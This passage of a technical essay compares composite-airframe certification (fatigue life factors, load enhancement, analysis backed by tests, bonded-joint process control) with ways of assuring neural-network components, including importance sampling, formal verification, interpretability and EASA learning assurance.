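Other programmes have used similar multiples. Airbus simulated 86,400 flights on its A350, equal to three design lives rather than the required two, according to CAPA's *Quick news* (2016). Boeing's *Bending the 777-9* (2026) reports more than 63,000 cycles so far in a test planned to last three lifetimes.

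### How many lifetimes are enough

Nominally identical parts can have very different fatigue lives. Engineers often describe the variation with the Weibull distribution, in which the fraction of parts that last longer than t is

e^(−(t/b)^a).

Here b sets the typical life, and the shape parameter a describes the scatter. When a is large, nearly all the parts fail at about the same age. When a is 1, they fail at a constant rate, so an old part is no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one.

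From this, Whitehead and colleagues calculate a life factor, which is the ratio between the average life in the test and the life that engineers can claim for the fleet:

N_F = Γ(1 + 1/a) ÷ [(−ln R) ÷ (χ² ÷ 2n)]^(1/a).

R is the proportion of structures that must reach the claimed life, and n is the number of structures tested. χ² is the 95 per cent point of the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, and allows for the small number of specimens. The gamma function, Γ, is a minor correction that is always between 0.88 and 1 here.

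For one airframe, χ² is 5.99. If 90 per cent of structures must reach the claimed life, the expression in square brackets is

0.105 ÷ 3.00 = 1 ÷ 28.4,

so the formula shrinks to

N_F = Γ(1 + 1/a) × 28.4^(1/a).

The same 28.4 led to the 29 specimens for a B-basis value. Scatter decides how much of that burden a single specimen can carry by lasting longer. For composite fatigue, with a = 1.25,

N_F = 0.931 × 28.4^0.8 ≈ 13.6 lifetimes.

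| Property | Shape, a | Factor for one specimen |
|---|---|---|
| Composite static strength | 20 | 1.15 times the load |
| Metal fatigue life, in the Navy study's example | 7.5 | 1.5 lifetimes |
| Metal fatigue life, if it varied more | 4 | 2.1 lifetimes |
| Composite fatigue life | 1.25 | 13.6 lifetimes |
| Life of anything that fails at a constant rate | 1 | 28.4 lifetimes |

The same formula explains why one static test can be quite convincing while one fatigue test is much less so. Considering only scatter in strength, a composite airframe that breaks at 115 per cent of limit load in a single test already meets the B-basis standard at limit load, and the rules require it to withstand 150 per cent.

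The two composite values come from *Certification Testing Methodology for Composite Structure, Volume I*, in which Whitehead, Kan and colleagues (1986) analysed large collections of earlier test results. They found that fatigue lives varied far more in composites than in aluminium. In a composite, a small change in load makes a large difference to fatigue life, so a specimen only slightly weaker than another may fail much sooner. For simplicity and caution, they recommended the most common shape values, which were lower than the averages. The average shape value for fatigue life, 2.17, would give a much lower life factor of 4.2.

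At the time, the Navy tested composite aircraft for two lifetimes, as it did metal ones. In the Navy study's examples, that shows 99 per cent reliability for a metal wing but only 32 per cent for a composite one. Whitehead and colleagues consider the 32 per cent figure pessimistic because it treats an airframe that survived the test as if it had failed at the end. The Navy also tested with unusually severe loads. If real loads were lower by a factor of 1.13, the same test would show 90 per cent reliability for the composite wing.

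### Raising the loads

A test of 13.6 lifetimes is hardly practical. At the pace of the 787 rig it would take about 18 years. Engineers shorten the test by multiplying the loads by a load enhancement factor,

F = (N_F ÷ N)^(a ÷ a_R),

where N is the number of lifetimes they are willing to run and a_R is the shape for the strength that remains after fatigue, about 20. For a test of 1.5 lifetimes,

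F = (13.6 ÷ 1.5)^(1.25 ÷ 20) ≈ 1.15.

Raising the loads by 15 per cent therefore replaces 12 lifetimes of testing. This works because strength varies little between specimens, while life varies a lot. If a slightly weak structure fails much sooner than an average one under the same load, a slightly higher load should make the average structure fail about as soon as the weak one. Overloading the test airframe lets engineers account for a weaker one that might be in the fleet.

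The load factor is a statistical device. Seneviratne (2016), in *Damage Tolerance Certification of Composite Structures*, stresses that the curve of load factor against test length differs from the usual curve of load against fatigue life, because each point on it is a different test that would give the same confidence. Engineers must apply the factor to both the lowest and highest loads in each cycle, because changing the ratio between them might change how the material fails, and the result would then no longer apply to ordinary flights.

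### Metal parts in the same airframe

The factor of 1.15 was worked out for composites, but a composite airframe usually contains metal parts too. Whitehead and colleagues warn that the factor makes the test excessively severe for those parts. A metal fitting that would have lasted for the aircraft's whole life may crack on the rig, and engineers must then decide whether it needs a redesign or cracked only because the test loads were higher than any aircraft will meet.

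Rare heavy loads slow the growth of existing cracks in metal, much as De Havilland's strength test protected its Comet cabin, but they make flaws grow in a composite. A test with many heavy loads therefore overstates the metal's fatigue life, while a test without them overstates the composite's. Seneviratne notes that manufacturers generally avoid this conflict by not using the same test article to assess fatigue in both materials.

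A single test can be made to work for both the composite and the metal. Whitehead and colleagues suggest keeping the ordinary loads unchanged and adding a few overloads. For a fighter's upper wing, they calculated that about ten loads per lifetime at 120 per cent of the normal maximum would test the composite as severely as raising every load, without testing the metal too severely. They wanted experiments to confirm this, and thought it might work less well for transport aircraft, which meet fewer heavy loads. Seneviratne describes a different compromise, in which engineers raise only the lighter loads. They keep the heaviest loads at their normal level but repeat them as often as the full life factor requires.

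### Newer materials

Composites and the methods of testing them have become more consistent since 1986. Seneviratne compares the Navy study's values with later ones from the National Institute for Aviation Research in Wichita.

| | Navy study, 1986 | Newer materials |
|---|---|---|
| Shape for fatigue life | 1.25 | 2.13 |
| Shape for strength | 20 | 26.3 |
| Life factor | 13.6 | 4.3 |
| Load increase for a test of 1 lifetime | 17.7% | 12.5% |
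| Load increase for 1.5 lifetimes | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| Load increase for 2 lifetimes | 12.7% | 6.3% |

Most manufacturers still use a load factor of 1.15, because they need far less data to show that it is conservative than to justify a lower one. In *Load-Life-Damage Hybrid Approach for Substantiation of Composite Aircraft Structures*, Seneviratne and Tomblin found even less scatter in specimens that already had impact damage. The shape parameter for these specimens ranged from about 2.4 with barely visible damage to 3.3 with large damage. They propose damaging the test airframe partway through the test and using a lower load factor from then on.

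The conclusions one can draw from the 787's full-scale test also depend heavily on the shape value, which engineers measured on much smaller specimens. If Boeing did not raise the loads, 3.75 lifetimes on one airframe would show 59 per cent reliability with the 1986 value and 87 per cent with the newer one. Both figures are cautious lower limits that give no credit for the more than 100,000 smaller tests in the programme.

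### Closed-loop simulation and flight trials

The nearest thing to a full-scale test for a learned component is to let it control something, as in a closed-loop simulation, where its output changes its next input. Suppose a runway-finding network places the runway two metres too far to the left. The simulated aircraft steers left, and the next image comes from a position that no recorded flight passed through. The network may then correct itself, or its errors may build up. A test on recorded images can't show which, because the network's output doesn't affect the next image.

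*Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) applies this to controllers that have learned to land an aircraft. Each simulated landing has its own operating conditions and random disturbances, and counts as safe if the touchdown meets set limits. The paper defines a controller's landing capability as its probability of landing safely. Like test-set error, this probability holds only for a particular mixture of conditions.

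The simulator may also be wrong, and checking it is the main reason to run flight trials as well, even though they are too short to measure rare failures. Engineers can fly an approach, reproduce it in simulation, and compare the images, the network's outputs and the aircraft's path. Similarly, they use strain gauges on a test wing to check the calculated stresses.

### Searching for failures

Engineers can also try to make the component fail. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) reviews how they do this for equipment that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. The simplest way is to vary the encounter, such as by making the other aircraft climb faster or pass nearer, until the system fails. In adaptive stress testing, a second learning program controls the scenario and learns to find the most likely failures.

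These searches are good at finding faults to repair, and a component that survives a thorough search deserves more confidence than one that nobody has tried to break. But they don't cover every scenario, so they can't guarantee performance. They also can't give a failure rate. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes a traffic simulator for driverless cars, explains that predefined scenarios don't have the same mix of situations as real traffic. If a car crashes in 12 of 100 difficult scenarios, that result doesn't show how often it will crash on the road.

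### Importance sampling as an acceleration factor

A load enhancement factor for a learned component would require a scale of severity along which failure becomes steadily more likely, and a measured relationship between results on that scale and ordinary use. Airframe engineers use load as the scale. They relate test results to ordinary use through the shape values, and they can check their methods against aircraft in service, as Boeing has done with its fatigue objectives.

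Running a frozen network for longer gives no such advantage if its failures arrive at a constant rate. Its Weibull shape parameter is then 1, as in the last row of the table of life factors, and one long run takes as much total test time as many short ones.

Testers can save some time by leaving out conditions that don't affect the result. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of testing for automated driving, mentions skipping conditions in which the system is switched off. This is safe, just as it is safe to leave hours of steady cruise out of a fatigue test. The review also discusses choosing routes with more dangerous situations, which saves more time but makes the test harder by an unknown amount. It suggests that importance sampling could be used to estimate that amount.

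Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in a test, then corrects the results for the change. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses it in a driving test at Mcity, a University of Michigan test site. The researchers began with simulated traffic and checked that its crash rates and crash types were realistic. They then built a second version in which one nearby vehicle is more likely to do something dangerous, while the others drive normally. The software chooses that vehicle's manoeuvre by multiplying how often real drivers make each one by how likely it is to cause a crash. Each run gets a weight equal to its probability in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the test.

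An invented example shows how much time this can save. Suppose that another car cuts in dangerously in one encounter out of 10,000, and that the driverless car crashes in 5 per cent of those cases. Its true crash rate is five per million encounters, so engineers would need 20 million ordinary encounters to see 100 crashes. If the simulator makes the other car cut in once in ten encounters, 20,000 encounters are enough. Each crash then has a weight of 1/1,000, and the estimate is

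100 × 0.001 ÷ 20,000 = 5 per million.

The test is a thousand times shorter and gives the right answer. In this respect importance sampling is better than a load enhancement factor, because the weights convert the results exactly to ordinary use without a severity scale. But engineers need to know how common each event is in service. If cars cut in twice as often as the simulator assumes, the true crash rate is twice the estimate.

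The greater danger is a fault in a situation that nobody thought to make more common in the test. Suppose the same car also crashes in one of every 100,000 ordinary encounters because of an odd shadow. Its true crash rate is then about 15 per million. The test contains only 18,000 ordinary encounters, so there is an 84 per cent chance that the fault never appears and the engineers report a rate of about 5 per million. If the fault appears once, that crash has a weight of 1.1 and raises the estimate to about 61 per million. The method is unbiased, meaning that the errors cancel out over many repetitions, but a regulator who sees only one test will most likely get a figure that is about a third of the true rate.

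This problem is especially difficult for learned components. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), the test software judges how dangerous a manoeuvre is by using a model of human driving in place of the car under test. It will therefore concentrate on situations that are hard for people. A neural network may fail in situations that people find easy, which the test includes no more often than ordinary traffic does. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) also says it is difficult to choose which situations to make more common, though engineers can adjust the choice over several rounds as they learn where the system fails.

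*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) offers a partial remedy, which it demonstrates on a car's cruise control and a small drone. The method first looks for the region where failures happen. It then draws some test cases from that region and the rest from the ordinary distribution, and calculates an upper limit on the probability of failure. If half the cases are ordinary, no case's weight can exceed 2, so one unlucky crash can't distort the result much. But failures outside the known region can only turn up among the ordinary cases, so the test finds them no faster than before. Ruling out an unknown fault that affects one input in ten million would still take about 30 million ordinary inputs.

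### Degraded sensors and near misses

Engineers could create a scale more like the airframe engineer's by adding fog, blur or electronic noise to the images in increasing, measured amounts and recording how often the network fails at each level. Unlike the weights in importance sampling, this scale would have to be related to ordinary use by experiment.

Suppose a runway-finding network is wrong on 10 per cent of images when visibility is 400 metres, 1 per cent at 600 and 0.1 per cent at 800. The error rate falls tenfold for every 200 metres, and if the trend continues it will be one in a billion at 2,000 metres. Now suppose the network also mistakes a wet taxiway for the runway in one image out of 100,000, whatever the visibility. At 800 metres this raises the error rate from 0.100 to 0.101 per cent, which nobody would notice. At 2,000 metres it accounts for almost all the errors, and the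 forecast of one in a billion is too low by a factor of 10,000.

Failure also might not become steadily more likely as the degradation gets worse. If the network has trouble with a low sun, a little fog could improve its results by dimming the glare, just as an occasional heavy load slows the growth of a crack in metal. Engineers would have to establish which failures each kind of degradation makes more common and which it hides.

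Near misses are another possible scale, and *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) proposes using them to predict road crashes. It puts the chance of a crash at between one in a million and one in a billion for each time step. Estimating such a rate to within about 10 per cent takes roughly 100 crashes, and so between 100 million and 100 billion time steps. Near misses are much more common. For a landing system, the equivalent would be each touchdown's distance from the centreline. If most landings are within 3 metres and a few are 8 metres off, engineers can estimate how often one will be 20 metres off and leave the runway. This estimate is reasonable for accidents that are larger versions of everyday errors, but useless for a different kind of failure, such as when a network that has always followed the centreline perfectly lines up with the taxiway instead.

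Whitehead and colleagues could recommend one pair of shape values because they had thousands of results from many laminates, and the scatter in fatigue life did not change significantly with load level. To do the same for networks, researchers would have to test many of them under both degraded and ordinary conditions until each had failed often enough to measure its error rate. They could do this for error rates of around one in 10,000, but getting from there to one in a billion would require a much longer extrapolation than airframe engineers make. The engineers' factor of 1.15 supports the claim that nine structures in ten will outlast the design life, and they rely on inspection to find the tenth before it breaks.

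## Analysis and formal proof

A full-scale static test applies only some of the loads an airliner must withstand, and engineers cover the rest by calculation. Some programs can prove that a statement about a neural network holds for every input in a region, including inputs that were never tested. Airframe engineers had to show that their calculations were reliable before they could use them in place of tests, and they did so without fully understanding how composites fail.

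### Analysis supported by test evidence

Section 25.307 of the Code of Federal Regulations lets a manufacturer show strength by analysis alone only for kinds of structure on which experience has shown the method to be reliable. For other structures, the manufacturer must run tests. Engineers gain that experience from building-block tests, in which they compare predicted strains with measured ones. Once the predictions have matched the results of enough tests on similar structure, engineers can use calculated strains for load cases that nobody tests.

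Strain is the amount of stretch divided by the original length, so a one-metre panel that stretches by 4 millimetres has a strain of 0.004. The analyst compares the strain at ultimate load with an allowable strain:

margin of safety = (allowable strain ÷ calculated strain) − 1.

If the allowable strain is 0.005, the margin is 0.25, and the panel could carry about 25 per cent more than ultimate load. A negative margin means the part needs a redesign.

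Engineers can calculate the strain in a laminate from theory because, as Feraboli explains, the properties of the separate plies predict its stiffness well. They have to break specimens to find the allowable strain, since no comparable theory predicts when the laminate will fail.

### Strength without a theory of failure

Researchers had been proposing failure theories for four decades when Feraboli reviewed them in 2009, but none could predict the start of damage across the range of loads and structures found on an aircraft. Theories that begin with the fibres and resin need quantities that are hard to measure, such as the strength of the bond between a fibre and the surrounding resin, and applying such a theory to a whole structure could require more computing power than a supercomputer has. Other theories begin with a single ply, but they ignore the stresses that remain after curing, and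 neighbouring plies affect each other in complex ways. Makers of large airliners did not accept ply-based theories for calculating margins.

They measured whole laminates instead. They broke thousands of coupons with different proportions of fibres in each direction and plotted the results, so an analyst could look up the allowable strain for a particular mix. One of Feraboli's examples has 57 per cent of its fibres along the main load, 29 per cent at 45 degrees and 14 per cent across. Without holes, its allowable strain is 0.0136 along the load, 0.0125 at 45 degrees and 0.0102 across.

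Bolt holes require a mixture of theory and measurement. For a round hole of radius R in a wide plate that is equally stiff in all directions, the stress beside the hole is

σ(x) = σ₀[1 + ½(R/x)² + (3/2)(R/x)⁴],

where x is the distance from the hole's centre and σ₀ is the stress far away. At the edge of the hole the stress is 3σ₀, so a perfectly brittle plate would break at a third of its normal strength. A carbon-fibre laminate does better because small splits and broken fibres near the hole relieve the stress. The usual method assumes that the laminate fails when the stress at a short distance d₀ from the edge reaches the strength it would have without a hole. With a hole of 3 millimetres' radius and a d₀ of 1 millimetre, the stress at that point is 1.76σ₀, and the laminate keeps 57 per cent of its strength.

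Engineers find the distance d₀ by breaking specimens with and without holes. It is not a true property of the material, so they have to repeat the tests for each family of laminates, for tension and compression, and for open and filled holes. The method is useful between measured cases but gives little guidance about a laminate unlike any of them. Manufacturers therefore keep their designs within the range where it works, with close to equal stiffness in all directions.

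Regulators thus certified composite airframes without a complete theory of failure. This precedent weakens the case for refusing to certify a network until somebody can explain why it fails. But composite engineers could use a reliable theory of strain to determine how close an untested part was to breaking, and there is no equivalent theory for networks.

### Certification by analysis

Manufacturers would like to calculate more and test less, an approach known as certification by analysis. For composite structures, this remains mostly an aim. Certification still relies heavily on physical tests, according to *Reliability of Composite Analysis*, a presentation by EASA specialists Herman and Doeland. EASA's *AMC 20-29 Composite Aircraft Structure* shares its technical content with the FAA circular of September 2009.

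Herman and Doeland distinguish a model's validation domain, the structures and loads for which tests have confirmed the model, from its application domain, those for which the manufacturer wants to use it. If tests confirmed a model on panels 3 to 8 millimetres thick and a new wing has 12-millimetre panels, the manufacturer has to justify using the model for that wing. Herman and Doeland would begin with new structures that resemble old ones and consider more novel structures later.

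In June 2026 Markus Fischer of DLR, the German aerospace research centre, also said certification by analysis had yet to arrive, and he expected it to replace only part of the testing (Aviation Week's *DLR Sees Certification By Analysis Helping To Mature Technology Sooner* (2026)). EUROCAE's *ED-342* sets out a method for judging how vertical take-off aircraft handle in flight, but it does not cover the strength of their structure.

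*Accelerating Aircraft Verification and Certification through an Integrated Virtual and Physical Testing* (2026) uses flutter to explain why matching simulations to physical test data remains a key challenge. Even a good match is not always enough. Lockheed's original flutter calculations and tests for the Electra both showed a safe aircraft, but neither included a damaged engine mount.

### Proving a property of a neural network

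Engineers know every weight in a frozen network, so a program can analyze exactly what the network computes. In formal verification, engineers specify a region of inputs and a property that the output should have throughout it. The verifier then searches for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the property. If it finds one, anyone can check it by running the network on that input. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for the whole region. It may also run out of time before doing either.

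Many verifiers specialise in networks built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, z). Such a unit passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Imagine a tiny network that estimates the vertical gap between two aircraft from their altitudes, a and b, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, b − a)

y = h₁ + 1.1h₂.

The correct weight would be 1, and 1.1 represents a small error left by training. Engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.2. A quick method is to bound each unit separately. Neither unit can exceed 1, so y cannot exceed 2.1. This is true but too loose to be useful, because it allows both units to reach 1 at the same time. The verifier therefore splits the problem into cases:

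- If a ≥ b, then h₂ = 0 and y = a − b, which is at most 1.
- If a < b, then h₁ = 0 and y = 1.1(b − a), which is at most 1.1.

Both results are below 1.2, so the property holds for every pair of altitudes. If the engineers had set a limit of 1.05, the verifier would have found the counterexample a = 0, b = 1, where y is 1.1. Only about one random input in 1,000 exceeds that limit, so a test with 1,000 random inputs would miss the fault more than a third of the time.

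Once each ReLU unit is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear formula whose maximum is easy to find. But 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid checking most of these by calculating quick bounds first. A unit that is on throughout the region doesn't need to be split into two cases, and if a bound already satisfies the property, the verifier can skip every case that bound covers. Small regions are easier to verify because fewer units switch on or off within them.

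### From collision avoidance to image networks

The best-known early example is ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. Werner and colleagues explain that ACAS X gets its advice from precalculated tables, which are hard to fit on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers trained neural networks to compress the tables, but the compression loses some information, so a network can give different advice from the table it replaces.

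In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a verifier called Reluplex and used it to check properties of 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks. Each network had 300 ReLU units. Its five inputs gave the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft, and its five outputs scored the possible advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. One property was that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

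*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest that now routinely includes these questions. Each tool had 116 seconds per question. Three tools settled all 186 questions, proving the stated property in 139 cases and finding an input for which a prototype broke it in the other 47, about a quarter of the total.

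The table gives results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN. A question counts as settled if the tool found either a proof or a valid counterexample.

| Network | Number of weights | What the verifier had to check | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice in stated encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Predictor of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | Prediction stays in range, or moves the right way, as sensor readings change | 62 of 62 |
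| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | Output stays close to a simple formula | 60 of 60 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label stays the same when pixels change slightly | 123 of 200 |
| Medium image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The same | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | The same, for changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |

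The rows are not strictly comparable, because the contributors removed the easiest questions from the sets for transformers and medium classifiers. But the number of weights is clearly a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Transformers are harder to verify than ReLU networks, even when they are small, because they contain more complicated operations.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, much as airframe designers choose laminates whose strength they can predict. One set of networks in the contest classifies small colour photographs into ten categories. When trained for pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, the standard network labelled 84 per cent of images correctly, and the verifier could prove that 66 per cent would keep their correct label under such changes. When it was trained for changes of up to 8/255, or about 3 per cent of the range,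 those figures fell to 57 and 35 per cent.

The verifiers can make mistakes too. The organisers could check a counterexample by running the network, but they had no equally simple check for a claimed proof. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. The contributors had removed the images with known counterexamples, so a false proof there could easily go unnoticed, and ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere in the contest. The overall winner gave one such answer, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had created it with an AI coding tool in two months. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. A regulator would probably want the same before relying on a proof, as well as some assurance about rounding, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, which aircraft computers do not use.

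### How hard the computation is

Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. A method that did could also be used to quickly solve many other hard problems, including 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, each with three conditions.

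A network can represent a 3-SAT problem directly. If 1 means true and 0 means false, the clause "p or not q or r" becomes

1 − max(0, q − p − r).

This equals 0 when p and r are false and q is true, and 1 otherwise. Each clause needs one ReLU unit, and further units rule out values between 0 and 1. A verifier that determines whether all the clauses can equal 1 at once has solved the 3-SAT problem. The 2026 contest included 100 networks of this kind, with up to 100 variables, and four tools answered every question correctly.

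NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so questions about ACAS Xu can still have quick answers. It also doesn't establish how slow the worst case must be. To estimate that, theorists often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, the same month. Any lower bound on network verification that assumed the hypothesis has lost that support.

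The NP-completeness result does not depend on the hypothesis, so it still stands. The refutation also does not make verification fast. A running time of 2^√n, for example, grows more slowly than an exponential but still requires about 10³⁰ steps for 10,000 variables. Translating a network into a 3-SAT problem also adds variables, which could cancel the gain.

Verifiers that can only run a model and observe its output face a different limit. In the worst case they must try every input, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out for language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 words. The paper concludes that proof is practical only when the inputs follow a description that a program can analyze, such as a formal grammar or a logical rule.

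### What nobody can specify

Engineers could write such a description for ACAS Xu because its inputs are physical quantities. "Another aircraft is close ahead and approaching" corresponds to a range of distances, angles and speeds. A camera image is a list of pixel values. Nobody can write a formula that picks out exactly the lists that show a runway, and faster computers would not change that.

The usual substitute is local robustness. A person labels an image, and the verifier tries to prove that the network will keep giving that label if each pixel changes slightly. Such a proof is useful evidence about sensitivity, one of the properties the FAA wants applicants to address. It is much weaker evidence that the network can recognise runways, since a network that answered "runway" to everything would pass on every picture of a runway.

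Each proof also covers very little. One set of questions in the contest concerned networks that recognise indoor objects as the camera moves. The winner settled 99 of the 100, but Ladner and colleagues give a hundredth of a millimetre as an example of the movements involved. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second travels that far in about a seventh of a microsecond. A distant runway changes more slowly in the image than nearby furniture does, so each proof might cover a longer stretch of the approach, but engineers would still need a great many proofs for one landing.

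Another substitute, used for the taxiing controller in the table, replaces the camera with a second neural network that generates images. The combined network takes the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The generator turns these into an image for the controller. Because there are only four inputs, engineers can state a property in physical terms. The contest produced 59 proofs and one counterexample.

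Those proofs apply only to images the generator can produce. If it never produces a wet taxiway or a parked lorry, the proofs do not cover those situations, however wide the range of positions. Engineers would have to compare generated images with real ones to show that the proofs are relevant. This is the same problem as the gap between Herman and Doeland's validation and application domains.

Composite engineers can specify exactly what load a part must carry, but they have no general theory of when it will break. Engineers working on image networks have a complete mathematical description of the network but cannot state mathematically what it should do. Formal proof is therefore most promising for learned components with a few physical inputs, such as those that avoid collisions or predict a part's remaining life.

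### Interpretability and failure mechanisms

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's output by identifying what its internal parts represent. Such an explanation could in principle help where nobody can write a specification. To be as useful as the Comet diagnosis was to other designers, an explanation of a network's error would have to identify an internal cause and predict which other inputs would trigger the same error.

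Current methods, most of them developed for language models, are not yet reliable enough. A common technique is to train a second network to imitate part of the model using features that people can label. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tests whether those features stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. In one example, rewording replaced features about growing a pathogen with features about workplace culture.

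They measured the effect on several models, including GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. With one kind of imitation network, replacing a single word with a synonym left only eight or nine of the 20 strongest features in the worst-affected layer, and a full paraphrase left about two. Another kind kept about 16 after the synonym and 11 after the paraphrase, so the explanation depends partly on the tool. The model itself is also unstable, since it changed its next-word prediction for 21 per cent of the single-word replacements.

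Ladner and Althoff then used formal verification to put an upper bound on how far the imitation could differ from the original. Retraining the imitation lowered that bound by about 90 per cent, but they could guarantee that a feature would survive rewording for only two or three of the 20 strongest features. They had to treat each layer separately because verifiers cannot yet handle the whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also obtains guarantees for GPT-2, but only for single early layers.

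A small network that finds runways may be easier to explain than a language model. Its developers could test an explanation the way airframe engineers test a strain calculation, by making predictions first. Suppose they believe that an internal feature responds to reflections and makes the network mistake wet taxiways for runways. They could use this explanation to predict which of several hundred unseen landings the network will get wrong, and then run the network on all of them. If the predictions were right on one set of landings after another, a regulator could reasonably give the explanation some weight for similar landings, even without a general theory of why networks fail.

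## Control of manufacture and control of training

Neither calculation nor inspection reveals a weak bond in a composite airframe, in which glue fills the joint and touches both surfaces but has not bonded to them chemically. The joint looks sound and may carry its full load when new, but it fails after years of heat and moisture, or sooner if a force peels the surfaces apart. Regulators rely mainly on control of the bonding process to prevent this. EASA's learning assurance applies a similar idea to neural networks, although engineers know much more about how the process affects the result for gluing than for training.

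### Why inspection misses a weak bond

Inspectors commonly check glued parts with ultrasound, which finds gaps because sound crosses them badly. A weak bond has no gap, so ultrasound can miss it. When the FAA issued its circular on composites in September 2009, nobody had reliably demonstrated an inspection method that could detect weak bonds at production scale, which is why the rules depend on process control. Researchers have kept working on the problem since, and the best equipment available now may do better.

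In a laboratory, engineers can recognise poor bonding by breaking the joint and looking at the pieces. If the glue has torn, leaving some on each piece, it stuck properly. If one piece is clean, the glue never stuck to it, which engineers call an adhesion failure. The FAA treats adhesion failure as unacceptable in every type of test, even when the joint breaks at a high load. The manufacturer must solve the problem before continuing with qualification.

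Peel tests reveal poor adhesion better than shear tests do because they concentrate the load at the edge of the joint. Both kinds of test destroy the joint, so engineers can use them only on samples, and the factory must make the aircraft's joints in the same way as the samples.

### What the factory controls

A material specification defines what the factory may buy, and a process specification defines how the factory uses those materials. For a glued joint, the process specification covers glue storage and mixing, surface preparation, clamping pressure, glue thickness, curing temperature, the cleanliness of the room and the training of the technicians.

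Workers have to activate the surface of a hardened composite part before glue will bond to it chemically, and metal parts also need chemical preparation. Prepared surfaces can pick up dirt and moisture, so the FAA wants close control of time and exposure between preparation and cure. It also recommends testing the process outside its permitted limits. For example, if a specification allows eight hours between preparing a surface and gluing it, engineers could make joints after 4, 8, 16 and 24 hours, age them in hot, damp air and peel them apart. If the joints are still good at 16 hours, the limit has a comfortable margin. If they fail soon after eight hours, a small timing error could leave an aircraft with a weak joint.

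Batch tests guard against gradual changes in what suppliers deliver. If glue must reach a peel strength of 50 units, and six successive batches measure 64, 62, 61, 58, 56 and 53, every batch passes. The factory could still see the decline by charting the results, which is why the FAA accepts statistical process control as an alternative to accepting or rejecting each batch on its own.

A new supplier has to make trial parts and show that they match the originals. Some flaws are invisible in a finished part, so the manufacturer also cuts up a few critical details to look for them. Records link each part to its materials, its permitted defects and any changes to the process. If an adhesion failure turns up in production, the manufacturer must immediately find the cause and isolate every affected part. If one turns up in service, it must isolate the affected aircraft, which good records could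 narrow down to, for example, the dozen built with glue from one drum.

### Three options for a critical joint

As it stood in 2009, section 23.573(a)(5) of the Code of Federal Regulations also required manufacturers of small aeroplanes to show, by one of three methods, that any bonded joint whose failure would destroy the aircraft could carry limit load. The FAA normally expected the same for larger aeroplanes and helicopters, through special conditions and issue papers.

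| Option | What the manufacturer does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limited disbond | Finds the largest unglued area at which the structure still carries the required load, and adds design features to stop a disbond exceeding it | A bad process can weaken every joint at once |
| Proof test | Applies the critical limit load to each critical joint on every production article | A weak bond can pass when new and lose strength later |
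| Inspection | Uses a repeatable and reliable method that ensures the strength of each joint | Nobody had demonstrated such a method for weak bonds at production scale by 2009 |

The first option works well against occasional local faults. Suppose that rows of fasteners divide a joint into 20 sections, and that the structure can survive the loss of any one. If local contamination spoils one section in 1,000, and the faults are independent, the chance that two or more of the 20 are bad is about one in 5,300. But if the factory used the wrong cleaning fluid all month, the faults are not independent, and all 20 sections may be bad. Engineers who combine several versions of a program make the same mistake when they assume that the versions fail independently.

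A different limitation of the proof test is that it measures strength only on the day of the test. If a joint has to carry 100 units at limit load, a weak bond might carry 160 when it leaves the factory but only 70 after ten years of damp. Testing every aircraft at the factory would not find that bond, however carefully the tests were run. The FAA relies on earlier durability tests of the bonding process to address this risk.

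The FAA says that none of the options replaces a qualified bonding process and rigorous quality control. For critical joints, it wants evidence about both the process and the product.

### Learning assurance

EASA, quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues, defines learning assurance as planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in a data-driven learning process. The finished component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and cope with new inputs and disturbances.

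Conventional aviation software follows a V-shaped process. Engineers work down one side of the V from aircraft requirements to code, then up the other side, testing first the code and then the larger systems that contain it. Learning assurance puts another V in front of this one, making a W. *CoDANN II* (2021), by EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, traces the W shape to a 2020 study. In the first V, engineers write requirements for the network, collect data, train the network and verify what it has learned. In the second, they turn the network into aircraft software and verify that version. They also check the data and the learning independently before testing the complete system against its requirements.

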